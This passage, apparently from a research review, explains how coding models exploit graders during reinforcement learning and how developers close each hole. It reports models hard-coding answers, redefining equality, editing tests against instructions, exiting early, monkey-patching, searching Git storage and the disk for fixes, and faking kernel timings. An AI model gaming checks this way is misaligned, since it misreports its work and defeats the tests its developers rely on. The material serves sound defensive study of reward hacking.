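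Tests meant to catch false passes brought no clear improvement. They caught only a quarter of the false passes and covered 143 of the 512 tasks. The benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches, so their scores can't show whether the model now writes fewer of them. There is currently stronger evidence of harm from false failures than from false passes, partly because the usual benchmarks are poor at detecting the latter.

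### Generating better tests

The obvious remedy for thin tests is to have a language model write more, but such a model often breaks the rules of the problem or gets the expected output wrong. Themis, the system by Ye and colleagues, avoids both errors by having the model write programs instead of individual tests:

1. The model turns the rules in the problem statement, such as the largest allowed number, into a program that checks whether an input is valid.
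2. It writes a second program that generates ordinary inputs, edge cases and large, difficult inputs.
3. The software discards invalid inputs and runs a reference solution on the rest to get the expected outputs.
4. Models of different sizes write faulty solutions, and the software keeps a small set of tests that still catches them. It also keeps the longest inputs, which expose slow programs, and the shortest.

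About 40% of the problems in TACO had five tests or fewer, although one contest test can contain many cases. Themis, using DeepSeek-R1 to write tests, caught 95.6% of faulty solutions, compared with 89.3% for TACO's original tests. Removing redundant tests left about 20 per problem, which still caught 94.7%.

Ye and colleagues trained four 7-billion-parameter models with each set of tests. Compared with the original tests, the Themis tests raised the average score on LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+ by 0.8 to 1.8 points. On a filtered part of KodCode, they raised the average from 57.7% to 58.8%. These gains are modest, and the detection rates may overstate how well Themis works because the faulty solutions used to measure them came from the same process as those used to choose the tests.

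RobustTests, by Zhang and colleagues, uses faulty programs to generate tests. A language model writes many faulty solutions, and the software keeps those that pass some but not all of the existing tests. The model then receives several of these solutions and writes inputs on which at least one should fail. After a validity check, the software groups the tests by which faulty programs they catch and picks from every group so that the selected tests don't all catch the same bug.

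Qwen3-32B scored 67.8% on LiveCodeBench after training with these tests and an all-or-nothing reward, compared with 65.4% when it trained with the same number of tests from the original collection. Leaving out either the new tests or the selection step lowered the score by about a point. The validity check rejected around 30% of the generated tests but missed some invalid ones.

### Training a model to write tests

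Fixed tests can't anticipate every mistake the policy will make later in training. Xu and colleagues therefore train one model both to solve problems and to write tests for its own programs. A useful test has to be sound, meaning that a correct program passes it, and it has to expose a wrong program. Rewarding both from the start gave a small model almost no successes to learn from, so training has two stages:

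- In the first, a test earns 1 if the reference solution produces the output that the model predicted and the test isn't a copy of an example in the problem.
- In the second, the test must also make one of the model's own recent wrong programs fail.

With one attempt per problem, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 28.6% to 37.0% on LiveCodeBench. When it wrote 32 programs and chose the one that passed the most of its own tests, it reached 48.8%, compared with 43.0% for the untrained model using the same procedure. The method makes the model better at choosing among its answers, but it does not fix false passes in the training reward, because the reward for solving problems still comes only from the dataset's tests.

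### Errors that the reference solution hides

All three methods need a reference solution, which many real programming tasks lack. Checking tests against one is still necessary. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests failed on the reference patch.

Harder tests can also reject correct programs. On one problem, Chambon and colleagues cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 20.3% to 3.0%, but the share of correct programs that passed fell from 100% to 80.5%. In other cases, their generated inputs broke the problem's rules or were so large that most correct solutions ran out of time. Checking the tests against a single reference solution may not reveal these faults, because that solution can be faster than other acceptable ones or happen to handle an input that the rules exclude.

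If the reference solution is wrong, adding tests makes matters worse. Themis and RobustTests both take their expected outputs from the reference, so if it mishandles lists with repeated numbers, every generated test with a repeated number contains the same mistake, and the reference passes them all. Correct programs then fail these tests, while programs with the same bug pass. Xu and colleagues' test writer would earn a reward for predicting the wrong output. Running a second, independently written solution can reveal the mistake, unless both programmers misread the problem in the same way.

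A reference solution can't show what the task description leaves out. Zhang, Xu and colleagues usually added the missing requirement to the issue instead of changing the tests. Only 184 of the 588 repairs they attempted passed a second audit, and they removed the other tasks.

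## How programs exploit the grader, and how each hole is closed

Faulty tests misjudge ordinary attempts at a task. An exploit earns the reward by breaking an assumption that the grader depends on. Most known exploits of code graders break one of six:

- The program computes its answer.
- A wrong answer fails the comparison.
- The tests run to the end.
- Nobody has changed the tests.
- The solution is not in the environment.
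- If speed counts, the measured time covers all the work.

### The program computes its answer

The simplest exploit is to look up the expected answers, as in the sorting example. The program can contain them or, if it can read the test file, copy them from there while it runs.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) measured how often coding agents exploit the grader when nothing prevents it, using 154 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent had ten minutes and could read and edit the problem, a solution file, the test cases and the script that runs them. The researchers withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

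The researchers looked for hard-coded answers, changes to the tests or the script, and heuristic solutions. A heuristic solution solves only part of the problem, for instance by trying every possibility for small inputs and printing 0 for large ones because 0 is usually right. The researchers call this undesirable but don't count it as reward hacking. Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which accepted only one of several valid answers or broke the problem's own rules.

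| Number of solutions | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers, 145 sound problems | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Edited test script, 145 sound problems | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Heuristic, 145 sound problems | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Hard-coded answers, 9 faulty problems | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Heuristic, 9 faulty problems | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The agents hard-coded answers in 4 of 435 attempts at sound problems and in 9 of 27 attempts at faulty ones. Hard-coding was almost the only way to pass some of the faulty problems, so repairing bad tests also removes some of the incentive to exploit the grader.

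The main defence against hard-coding is to grade with tests the agent can't see, and to keep some tests out of the reward as a check. In this study, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed a withheld one. Seven were exploits, three were heuristics, and four were ordinary attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Failing a withheld test is therefore a reason to inspect a program, but it doesn't prove that the program is an exploit. Passing doesn't prove much either, as three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed all the tests, visible and withheld.

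A language model that read the problem and the final program was a better detector. On 308 solutions from Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5 missed two of the twelve exploits that human reviewers had confirmed and wrongly flagged three other solutions. Four of these five errors were on problems with faulty tests, where what counts as an exploit is debatable. The reviewers mainly checked solutions that at least one detector had flagged, so these figures probably leave out any exploit that every detector missed.

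Software that monitored the test files for changes was less useful. It flagged only Gemini, and every flagged solution was correct. Gemini had usually deleted the test script after passing, apparently because it tends to clean up its own files.

### A wrong answer fails the comparison

In Python, a class can define what "equal" means for its own objects. A program can therefore return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test expects.

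*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the task and only an exploit could pass. One altered test, for the web framework Django, required a single error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrapped the error code in a class whose objects are equal to every string.

Other models passed such tests by writing code that stored information between calls. OpenAI's o3 made two objects unequal until the test compared their order, and equal after that. Claude Sonnet 3.7's code counted the calls to a function and returned a different database name on the second call.

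To fix this, the grader can run the program in its own process, have it send back its result as plain text or numbers, and compare that result in another process that loads none of the program's code. A custom definition of equality then can't affect the comparison. Starting a new process for every test case also resets any counters.

This works for contest problems and single functions. But a software project's tests normally import the project's own classes and compare their objects directly, so the agent's code and the tests share a process. Developers then have to use weaker protections, such as checking that a result has exactly the expected type.

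### The tests run to the end

When a process ends, it passes a number called an exit code to the operating system, and 0 means success. If the grader checks only the exit code, a program can earn the reward by ending the test process with code 0 before any tests run. Gui lists this among the known exploits, and researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model had done it during training. Deshpande and colleagues catalogue related exploits, such as suppressing the errors that failing tests raise or extending the time limit until a slow program passes.

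The grader should instead require a recorded result for every test. Mishra and colleagues use a random completion marker for this purpose, but code that shares a process with the test software may be able to read the marker from memory. It is safer for the grader to start the program separately for each input and keep the results in its own process. If the program then exits early, it produces no output and fails that test.

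### Nobody has changed the tests

An agent that can write to the test files can delete or weaken a failing test. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tasks, a test for the machine-learning library scikit-learn wrongly required two references to the same class to be different objects. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had instructions not to modify the tests, but it reversed the condition and added a comment explaining why the original was wrong.

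Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access to the tests in repository tasks. Agents that couldn't see the tests almost never passed an impossible task, but they also solved fewer tasks in the original benchmark because they couldn't check their work. Read-only access restored normal performance and prevented edits, which helped most with models like Claude Opus 4.1, whose usual exploit was to edit the tests. It didn't stop programs from recognising a particular test or redefining equality.

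Combining these protections gives a grading procedure for repository tasks:

1. The agent works in a container that has no hidden tests.
2. When it finishes, the software saves its changes to the source code and shuts the container down, along with any processes the agent left running.
3. The software starts a fresh container at the base commit and applies the changes.
4. Only then does it add the hidden tests and the original test settings, overwriting any files with the same names.
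5. It runs the tests without network access, under an account that can't write to the test files or the recorded results.

Adding the tests last keeps the agent from reading or replacing them. But the submitted code still runs alongside the tests, and as it loads, it can replace a function of the test framework in memory, such as the one that reports failures, without changing any file. Programmers call this *monkey-patching*. The grader can check whether important functions are still the originals, but only the functions its developer thought of.

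### The solution is not in the environment

A task built from a real repository has a published fix. Resetting the project to the base commit in Git, the usual system for recording versions of software, moves a pointer but leaves later versions on the disk until a clean-up removes them. Those versions may include the fix. Gui cites reports of agents finding fixes this way on several benchmarks. An analysis by Cursor, which makes coding tools, found that for most of the tasks one leading model solved, it had recovered the fix instead of working it out.

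To close this hole, developers have to delete every branch, tag and log entry that points to a later version, then purge the versions that nothing points to. They also have to block the network and make sure the container holds no newer copy of the software.

Gui took these steps for the 20 difficult tasks in *Coding or Cheating?* and recorded what agents did when there was nothing to find. The tasks came from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Eight models, plus Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, had three runs at each task. They could read files and plan a fix, but not edit anything. Gui sorted their searches by severity:

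- **Low:** looking for the fix in later versions of the project, including attempts to download it
- **High:** searching Git's internal storage for versions that no branch or tag points to
- **Critical:** searching the rest of the disk for newer source code or hidden tests, or probing the limits of the sandbox.

Routine browsing of the project's history did not count, nor did remembering the fix from training.

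Nearly every model searched for the answer on some tasks, typically after an ordinary attempt had stalled. No model did so on two simple tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched in nine and Kimi K2.7 Code in one. Kimi's one search was on a task to repair a faulty build, which is a good reason to inspect installed packages. Claude Opus 4.8 did the same on that task and made no other searches across all 20 tasks.

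On one Linux task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the copied repository. It searched Git's storage, tried to use the network and scanned the disk before making its own plan. GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that FFmpeg had fixed a particular bug and tried to download the code. When that failed, it worked out a fix by analysis.

Gui believes the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. That is plausible, but the study didn't train any models, so it can't test the explanation. The study also defines cheating strictly. It counts checking whether a newer version has already fixed a bug, which a human engineer would often do, and some routine commands, such as listing installed libraries.

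The model can still attempt such a search in a cleaned environment, but the search will fail. On a developer's own computer, the same search could reach other projects and passwords. Cleaning also can't remove fixes the model has memorized, so the model may still earn the reward by reproducing a well-known fix without any debugging.

### The measured time covers all the work

Rewarding speed requires a timer, which creates more ways to cheat. The best-documented cases involve *kernels*, programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). The usual task is to write a kernel that gives the same results as code written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, but runs faster. KernelBench is a widely used set of about 250 such tasks.

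In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system it said could make code 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch. According to Import AI (2025), an outside user who examined some of the kernels noticed that the system had found a way around the correctness check. Sakana AI acknowledged this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The exploit used a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory.

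Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one such exploit. A kernel that does nothing appears correct and extremely fast if the grader reads its output from the same memory where the reference code left its own. Computing the reference output in a separate process prevents this.

Sakana AI's system used evolutionary search instead of reinforcement learning. Language models with fixed weights repeatedly rewrote the best programs found so far, and selecting programs by a faulty score was enough to produce exploits.

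In the company's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but 1.49 times after excluding the tasks with known loopholes.

Some of those loopholes were in the tasks. In one type of task, the last steps turned every input into an output of all ones, so a kernel could skip the calculation and still return the correct result. Whether this is an exploit is debatable, since a good programmer would also remove unnecessary work, but such a task doesn't measure how well the model writes kernels. Scaling Intelligence Lab fixed the order of the operations, and Lange and colleagues test kernels with several input settings.

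#### Exploits found during training

*CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a model with GRPO and a reward for speed. A GPU can run several queues of operations, called streams, at once, but the grader timed only the main one. Of 250 generated programs, 82 moved work to other streams, and the average speedup appeared to be 18-fold. The developers changed the timer to wait for every stream to finish.

They also found programs that returned an unfinished object and did the calculation only when the correctness check read it, after the timer had stopped. Others reduced the size of the problem, or stored results and returned them when an input had the same memory address as an earlier one. After the repairs, the mean speedup was 3.12 times and the median was 1.42 times. The mean includes one speedup of 120 times, which calls for some caution because the benchmark has known loopholes.

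Some models earn the reward for correctness without writing a useful kernel. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes programs that contain a new kernel but never run it. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists others that call the original code and then pass the result through a kernel that only copies it.

*Kevin* (2025) explains why such copies are a particular problem under GRPO. When a small model couldn't write a correct kernel, the copied reference code was probably the only output in the group with a positive reward, so normalisation gave it a large advantage. The developers switched to a stronger starting model, but it rewrote only the easy steps and left the slow ones in PyTorch, so they later gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's own operations.

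*Dr. Kernel* uses a profiler, which records what code runs, to find kernels that never execute. A profiler alone wouldn't catch another exploit on the GPT-5 list, in which the kernel runs but the program ignores its result.

#### Repairing the timer

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran a kernel-writing agent on 235 tasks at NVIDIA, and their checks flagged 14.5% of its submissions. The table lists the main exploits they observed and how their grader handles each one.

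| Exploit | Defence |
|---|---|
| Moving work to a background thread or a second stream | Count the threads and forbid extra streams |
| Returning an object that calculates its value later | Accept only ordinary, fully calculated arrays |
| Returning a stored result | Copy the inputs to new memory addresses for every run |
| Calculating correctly only the first time | Check several runs with random inputs |
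| Replacing the timing function | Check that the function's memory address hasn't changed |
| Calculating with less precision than the task requires | Allow smaller numerical errors |

Forbidding extra streams rules out some legitimate solutions, because extra streams can speed up some programs. Some submissions contained ready-made machine code disguised as text, which a review of the source code can't assess. Lin and colleagues use a language model to look for more complicated exploits, and a person reviews any kernel that might become a new baseline. According to Scaling Intelligence Lab, new exploits appear after each repair and are often harder to detect.

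The physical limits of the hardware provide a check that doesn't depend on knowing the exploit. A kernel can't finish sooner than

minimum time = max( operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / peak bytes per second )

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An NVIDIA H100 can perform about 990 trillion per second at the usual precision, so this takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, so the calculation sets the limit, and any measured time below 0.138 milliseconds must be wrong. Checking times against this limit can't detect an exploit that makes a slow kernel look moderately fast.

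*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs the kernel inside a complete AI system instead of timing it alone. One process measures how quickly the system produces text and another checks its accuracy, and the kernel can't access either process. Later steps use the kernel's output immediately, so any work it postpones either adds to the total time or causes errors. Running a whole system for every rollout takes much more computation, and a real improvement to one kernel may hardly change the total time.

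Published kernels can contain exploits too. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed the fastest kernel for each of 59 problems in Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels before comparing its own results with them. If a kernel was an exploit or only called PyTorch, the paper rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

### When the tests contradict the task

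When a test contradicts the task description, an agent has to choose which to follow. ImpossibleBench creates this conflict on purpose by altering tests so that they either contain one wrong expected value or require two different results for the same input. It applies both alterations to each of 349 repository tasks and 103 contest problems. For the repository tasks, Zhong and colleagues confirmed that neither the original fix nor the unchanged program could pass the altered tests.

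In the main experiments, the agents were told to follow the description and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 54% of the repository tasks with conflicting tests.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models passed impossible contest problems. GPT-5 passed more than 85% of them when told to implement the function without changing the tests, but only 1% when told to stop if a test was faulty. With the stricter wording, o3 still passed 33%. On repository tasks, the stricter wording lowered GPT-5's pass rate only from 66% to 54%.

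Letting the agents ask for human help worked better there. If an agent wrote a particular phrase to request it, the session ended at once. This reduced the share of impossible tasks passed from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Some passes in these experiments are not clearly dishonest. The loosest instructions told the agent to follow the description and also to pass all the tests. It couldn't do both, so it had to disobey one instruction. Gabor and colleagues note that correcting a wrong test is arguably desirable, even if the instructions forbid it. An agent that corrects the test and says so also gives the user useful information, unlike one that hides a special case in the program.

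Sometimes even the agent's explanation doesn't show whether it exploited the test deliberately. One task was to stop Django from using two outdated option names, but the altered test required an outdated name to take priority over its replacement. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility. A second model checking for exploits accepted the argument. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

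Training on such tasks is harmful regardless of the agent's reasons. If the grader rewards only passing, an agent that stops and reports the faulty test gets 0, the same as one that fails, and only exploits earn a positive reward. Developers therefore need to remove contradictory tasks or reward agents for correctly reporting the fault.

### Recognising an exploit in a long session

Technical fixes mostly cover known exploits, so developers also have to look for new ones in finished sessions. Deshpande and colleagues tested how well language models can do this using TRACE, a benchmark of 517 coding sessions of about 26 messages each. Of these sessions, 268 contain exploits, which fall into 54 types, from deleting tests to searching the web for a solution. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, and three software engineers reviewed them and accepted about 81%.

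The best model, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it judged one session at a time and 63% when it compared sessions in groups of ten. This rate is a macro F1 score, not the share of exploits found. It combines how many of a model's verdicts are right with how many cases it finds, averaged over sessions with and without exploits. Tossing a coin for each session would score about 50%, so by this measure even the best model did worse than chance when judging one session at a time. Claude Opus 4.5 never raised a false alarm but missed a large share of the exploits. Its score improved by 34 points in groups of ten.

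The models were fairly good at identifying mechanical exploits such as edited tests. They did much worse when they had to understand the purpose of the task, such as when an agent had taken the solution from information it shouldn't have used. They also tended to classify a session as harmless if the user had accepted the result or the agent had openly described its shortcut.

These results are much worse than those of the judge in EvilGenie, which read short contest programs. In a study by Zhong and colleagues, models similarly detected 86–89% of exploits on contest problems but only 42–65% on repository tasks. Part of TRACE's difficulty is artificial, because its sessions were written under instructions to make the exploits subtle. Its list of exploit types also includes excessive comments and slow algorithms, which are ordinary bad programming unless the reward encourages them.

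GRPO already compares rollouts within a group, so a developer could give a judge the whole group to compare at once. This works best while exploits are rare. The models in TRACE were better at naming the exploit when 90% of the sessions in a group were harmless than when only 25% were. If most rollouts in a group share an exploit, a judge has few normal attempts to compare them with.

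## How training turns a rare exploit into a habit

Training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has sampled it. Once the grader rewards the exploit, each update makes the policy more likely to use it again, until nearly every rollout for a task earns the same reward. The 2025 experiment in *Steering RL Training* shows this process from start to finish in a small model.

### A test function that programs could replace

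The policy was Qwen3-4B, and its tasks were medium and hard LeetCode problems. The grader ran the tests by calling a function named `run_tests()`. In Python, a later definition replaces an earlier one with the same name, so an answer could define its own `run_tests()` and the grader would call that instead. The prompt stated only that a function with that name would evaluate the solution, not that an answer could replace it.

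A correct program earned full reward in this setup, unlike in ImpossibleBench, where only an exploit can pass. The researchers counted an answer as an exploit if it passed its own version of the test function but failed the real LeetCode tests. Any answer that defined the test function counted as an attempted exploit, even if its program was correct.

They trained with GRPO for 200 steps, using 256 rollouts per step, 16 for each of 16 tasks. A run took about three hours on four GPUs.

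### Waiting for a rewarded exploit

Before training, 0.09% of the model's answers were exploits or attempts. The chance that a batch of 256 contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0009)²⁵⁶ ≈ 21%

so an attempt should turn up about every four or five steps. But this rate also counts attempts that fail, as well as correct programs that would have passed anyway. If only one attempt in ten earned a reward that its program didn't deserve, a batch would contain such an exploit just 2.3% of the time.

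The evaluation had 113 problems with ten answers each, so the 0.09% rate is equivalent to one answer in 1,130. If it is based on a single answer, the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

The policy took 80 to 100 steps to start exploiting the loophole regularly. Most of that delay was probably the slow early growth that follows from how the update works. At the initial rate, the policy would have made about 18 attempts in the first 80 steps, so the delay wasn't just a wait for the first attempt.

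### Why growth is slow and then sudden

If one program in a group of 16 exploits the grader and the other 15 fail, the exploit gets the same large advantage as a lone correct program would, √15 or about 3.87. Without the exploit, all 16 rewards would be equal and every advantage would be zero. Dynamic sampling makes the problem worse because it replaces groups with equal rewards but keeps this one.

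How far one such update spreads depends on how much the policy's answers to different tasks have in common. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a formula in which the change in a rollout's probability is proportional to its current probability multiplied by a sum over the rollouts in training, including those for other tasks. Each term in the sum contains the training rollout's probability, its advantage, and a number for how strongly an update on one of the two rollouts affects the other.

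If all exploits resemble one another, a rare exploit's probability grows slowly for two reasons. The exploit seldom appears in a batch, and when it does, the update raises its probability only in proportion to its current value. Both effects scale with the probability, so doubling it makes it grow about four times as fast.

For illustration, suppose each rewarded exploit raises the odds of further exploits by about 10%, and the policy starts at 0.09% with 256 rollouts per step. Ignoring luck and the effect of all other rollouts, the share grows like this:

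| Share of rollouts that exploit the grader | Step |
|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0 |
| 0.18% | 22 |
| 0.9% | 39 |
| 5% | 43 |

The first doubling takes half of the time. A developer who looks at a few dozen rollouts at step 39 would probably see nothing wrong. The 10% is invented, and common optimisers rescale the updates, so only the shape of the curve carries over to real runs. The research group Geodesic describes similar "rich-get-richer dynamics" in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*.

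The growth slows again as more programs in the group pass, whether honestly or through the exploit:

| Other programs in the group of 16 that pass | Advantage of one exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87 |
| 3 | 1.73 |
| 7 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0 |

When all 16 programs exploit the grader, they earn the same reward, so the group again provides no training signal. Nothing pushes the policy back towards honest work, because a correct program would earn the same reward as the exploits.

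### The result, and the runs without the loophole

After training, about 79% of the answers to the test problems were exploits. Another 14% were correct but replaced the test function anyway, so the model tried to override the grader in about 93% of all answers. The untrained model solved about 12% of these problems, so the trained model may have kept much of its original skill while adding a fake test function to nearly every answer. In some runs, though, correct answers with a replaced function became rarer towards the end, and plain exploits took their place.

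Two controls, the untrained model and a model trained on the same problems without the loophole, had exploit rates of about 0%, so ordinary training on these problems doesn't produce the habit. During evaluation, the researchers also drew the function's name at random from ten similar names, so the policy hadn't merely memorised `run_tests`.

Some replacement functions returned immediately, some printed the test values without comparing them, and some tested the program against its own wrong answers. Others checked only the simple examples from the problem statement. These are hard to distinguish from a programmer's ordinary quick check, so some of the 79% may be failed attempts to solve the problem rather than exploits.

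The exploit might also have arisen because the prompt could be read as asking the model to supply the tests. To check this, the researchers clarified the test function's purpose in one variant of the prompt and stated in another that defining the function would override the evaluation. The policy still learned the exploit in both, but the final rate was only about 21% with the more detailed description of the function. They ran each variant only once, so the lower rate could be due to chance, but the wording may have mattered a good deal.

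### What sets the speed

The initial probability matters most in the early phase. In the illustration above, a policy that starts at 1.2% reaches 5% in under three steps, while one that starts at 0.09% takes 43.

Whether an exploit becomes a habit also depends on how often honest attempts pass. GRPO gives the same advantage to an exploit and a correct program in the same group. But an answer that replaces the tests passes almost every time, while the untrained model solved only about 20% of the training problems. Averaged over many groups, answers that exploit the grader therefore get a higher advantage than answers that don't. The difference is close to zero on tasks that the policy nearly always solves.

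Group size has two opposing effects on how strongly training reinforces a rare exploit. With 256 rollouts per step, a developer can use 16 groups of 16 or 4 groups of 64. The expected number of exploits is the same, but an exploit that is the only success in its group gets an advantage of 3.87 in a group of 16 and 7.94 in a group of 64. A larger group is also more likely to contain a correct program, which lowers the exploit's advantage. If 5% of programs are correct, the other 15 programs in a group of 16 all fail 46% of the time, and the other 63 in a group of 64 all fail only 4% of the time. Large groups therefore amplify exploits mainly on tasks that the policy can hardly solve. Without the division by the standard deviation, the only success in a group gets an advantage of 0.94 or 0.98, so group size makes little difference to its advantage.

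An exploit that works on every task spreads much faster than one that works on a single task. The training set had 992 problems, and with 16 per step, each came up about once every 62 steps. A program that hard-codes the answers to one problem could therefore be reinforced in at most three or four of 200 steps, while replacing the test function can earn a reward in every group of every batch. This would help explain why Zhang found so little damage from natural false passes.

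### Exploits learned before reinforcement learning

Most models learn to imitate examples before reinforcement learning, and those examples can contain exploits. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of such exploits in a small environment. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine the given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives, and may rewrite, two files, one with the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the answer, and the other with the test.

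The training reward is 1 if the test in the returned files passes. The true score, which training never uses, is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle. A rollout is an exploit if its reward is 1 and its true score is 0. Arithmetic is easy to check, so the researchers could count exploits exactly, without a language model as judge.

They first trained eight instruction-tuned models directly with GRPO. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the test. The other six got better at the puzzle.

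The researchers then trained the resistant models to imitate solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. When o4-mini couldn't find an answer, it occasionally altered the test. The researchers kept every solution that passed, as developers commonly do, so the exploits stayed in the data. They made up about 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining examples.

Right after imitation training, the models almost never exploited the test. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, most had begun to exploit it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended with exploit rates above 96%, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20% and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Khalifa and colleagues suggest differences in earlier training as a possible reason but didn't test this. When they removed the exploits from the examples given to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same reinforcement learning produced almost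 no exploitation, so the 190 examples caused it in that model.

The examples also determined which exploit the model learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had imitated o4-mini, nearly always rewrote the test to accept anything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had no such examples, and in about 60% of its answers it changed the target number to match an expression it could already compute.

In some models, exploits took over after the true score stopped rising. In others, exploits replaced correct solutions that the models had been producing.

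Khalifa and colleagues trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. All three models began exploiting the reward earlier when the set contained more exploits. Llama-3.2-3B reached an exploit rate of about 80% with every set, while Qwen2.5-3B ended at about 19% with the 5% set and around 50% with the other two.

They conclude that the proportion of exploits matters, rather than the absolute number. Their experiment can't quite establish this, because the total number of examples was fixed, so the two rose together. But a comparison between their two experiments supports the conclusion. Llama-3.2-3B largely resisted about 190 exploits among 15,599 examples but not 100 among 2,000. This is only a hint, because the two imitation runs also differed in length.

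*Right in the Right Way* (2026) reproduced the basic result in the same environment. With exploits making up 10% of the examples, a model given ordinary training on the test reward again quickly learned to exploit it.

### Measuring what an update selects for

The same arithmetic applies to any feature of the policy's answers, including features that have no effect on the reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, express it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

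change in the trait's frequency = covariance of ω and s

In the earlier example of eight equally likely programs, one update raised the probability of each of the two passing programs to 14.8% and lowered that of each failing program to 11.7%. Suppose both passing programs and one failing program contain comments. Although the tests ignore comments, the share of programs with comments rises from 37.5% to 41.3%, an effect the researchers call hitchhiking.

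If no answer has the trait, s is always 0 and the covariance is zero, so the trait can't grow. Soubki and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial policy that chose among 16 answers to each of 512 prompts. Traits that tended to accompany good answers spread, those that tended to accompany bad ones declined, and absent ones stayed absent. Language models give almost every text some probability, so the main uncertainty about a real exploit is how long it will take to be sampled.

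Researchers trained a 500-million-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint in each prompt that was right some of the time. Only correct answers earned a reward. When at least half of the training hints were right, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. A shortcut can become a habit even if it sometimes fails, as long as it works more often than the model's own attempts.

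The equation closely matched the measured changes, as expected, because it is true by algebra when the definition of the trait stays fixed. Calculating ω requires the updated model, so the equation can only describe a trait's spread after the update. It also doesn't show why the trait spread. Replaced test functions could become more common because they earn rewards themselves or because they tend to appear in programs that pass anyway, and the two cases call for different fixes.

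Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses that question with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to measure each training pressure that makes a trait more or less common, so that developers can change the pressure responsible instead of suppressing the resulting trait. The researchers verified it on several models and training pipelines. They argue that measurements could settle debates about why traits spread, which have so far relied mostly on qualitative arguments.

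### A toy model of reward-seeking

A model is *reward-seeking* when it reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts on its conclusion. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from exploiting the reward. For example, a model might consider hard-coding the tests but decide against it because a grader would probably notice. That model is reward-seeking, but it has not used an exploit. A model can also stumble on an exploit with no notion of a reward.

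*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to ask when training should favour such reasoning. In each environment (a type of task with its own grader), let z be the probability that a rollout is reward-seeking, x the average reward of those rollouts, and y the average reward of the rest. Then

expected reward = z × x + (1 − z) × y

At the start, z is very small. Training changes all three quantities under these assumptions:

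- Both ways of working can eventually earn full reward, and each improves faster the more rollouts use it.
- Progress in one environment carries over to others, more so if they are similar.
- Getting better at the task without reward-seeking doesn't help the reward-seeking rollouts, or the reverse.
- Training covers all environments at once.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over the ordinary approach in two ways. It may earn more reward from the start (a skill gap), provided the ordinary approach doesn't catch up too quickly. Or it may start out earning the same reward but improve faster (a learnability gap).

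Whether an exploit spreads probably depends largely on how much more reward it earns than honest attempts. Suppose an exploit earns 0.9 on average and honest attempts earn 0.3. The exploit spreads because of the 0.6 difference, but if honest attempts improve to 0.9 while the exploit is still rare, the difference disappears and the exploit stops spreading. In Countdown-Code, the six models that did not take up the exploit at first all improved at the puzzle instead. This fits the explanation, but nobody has checked whether the improvement kept the exploit from spreading.

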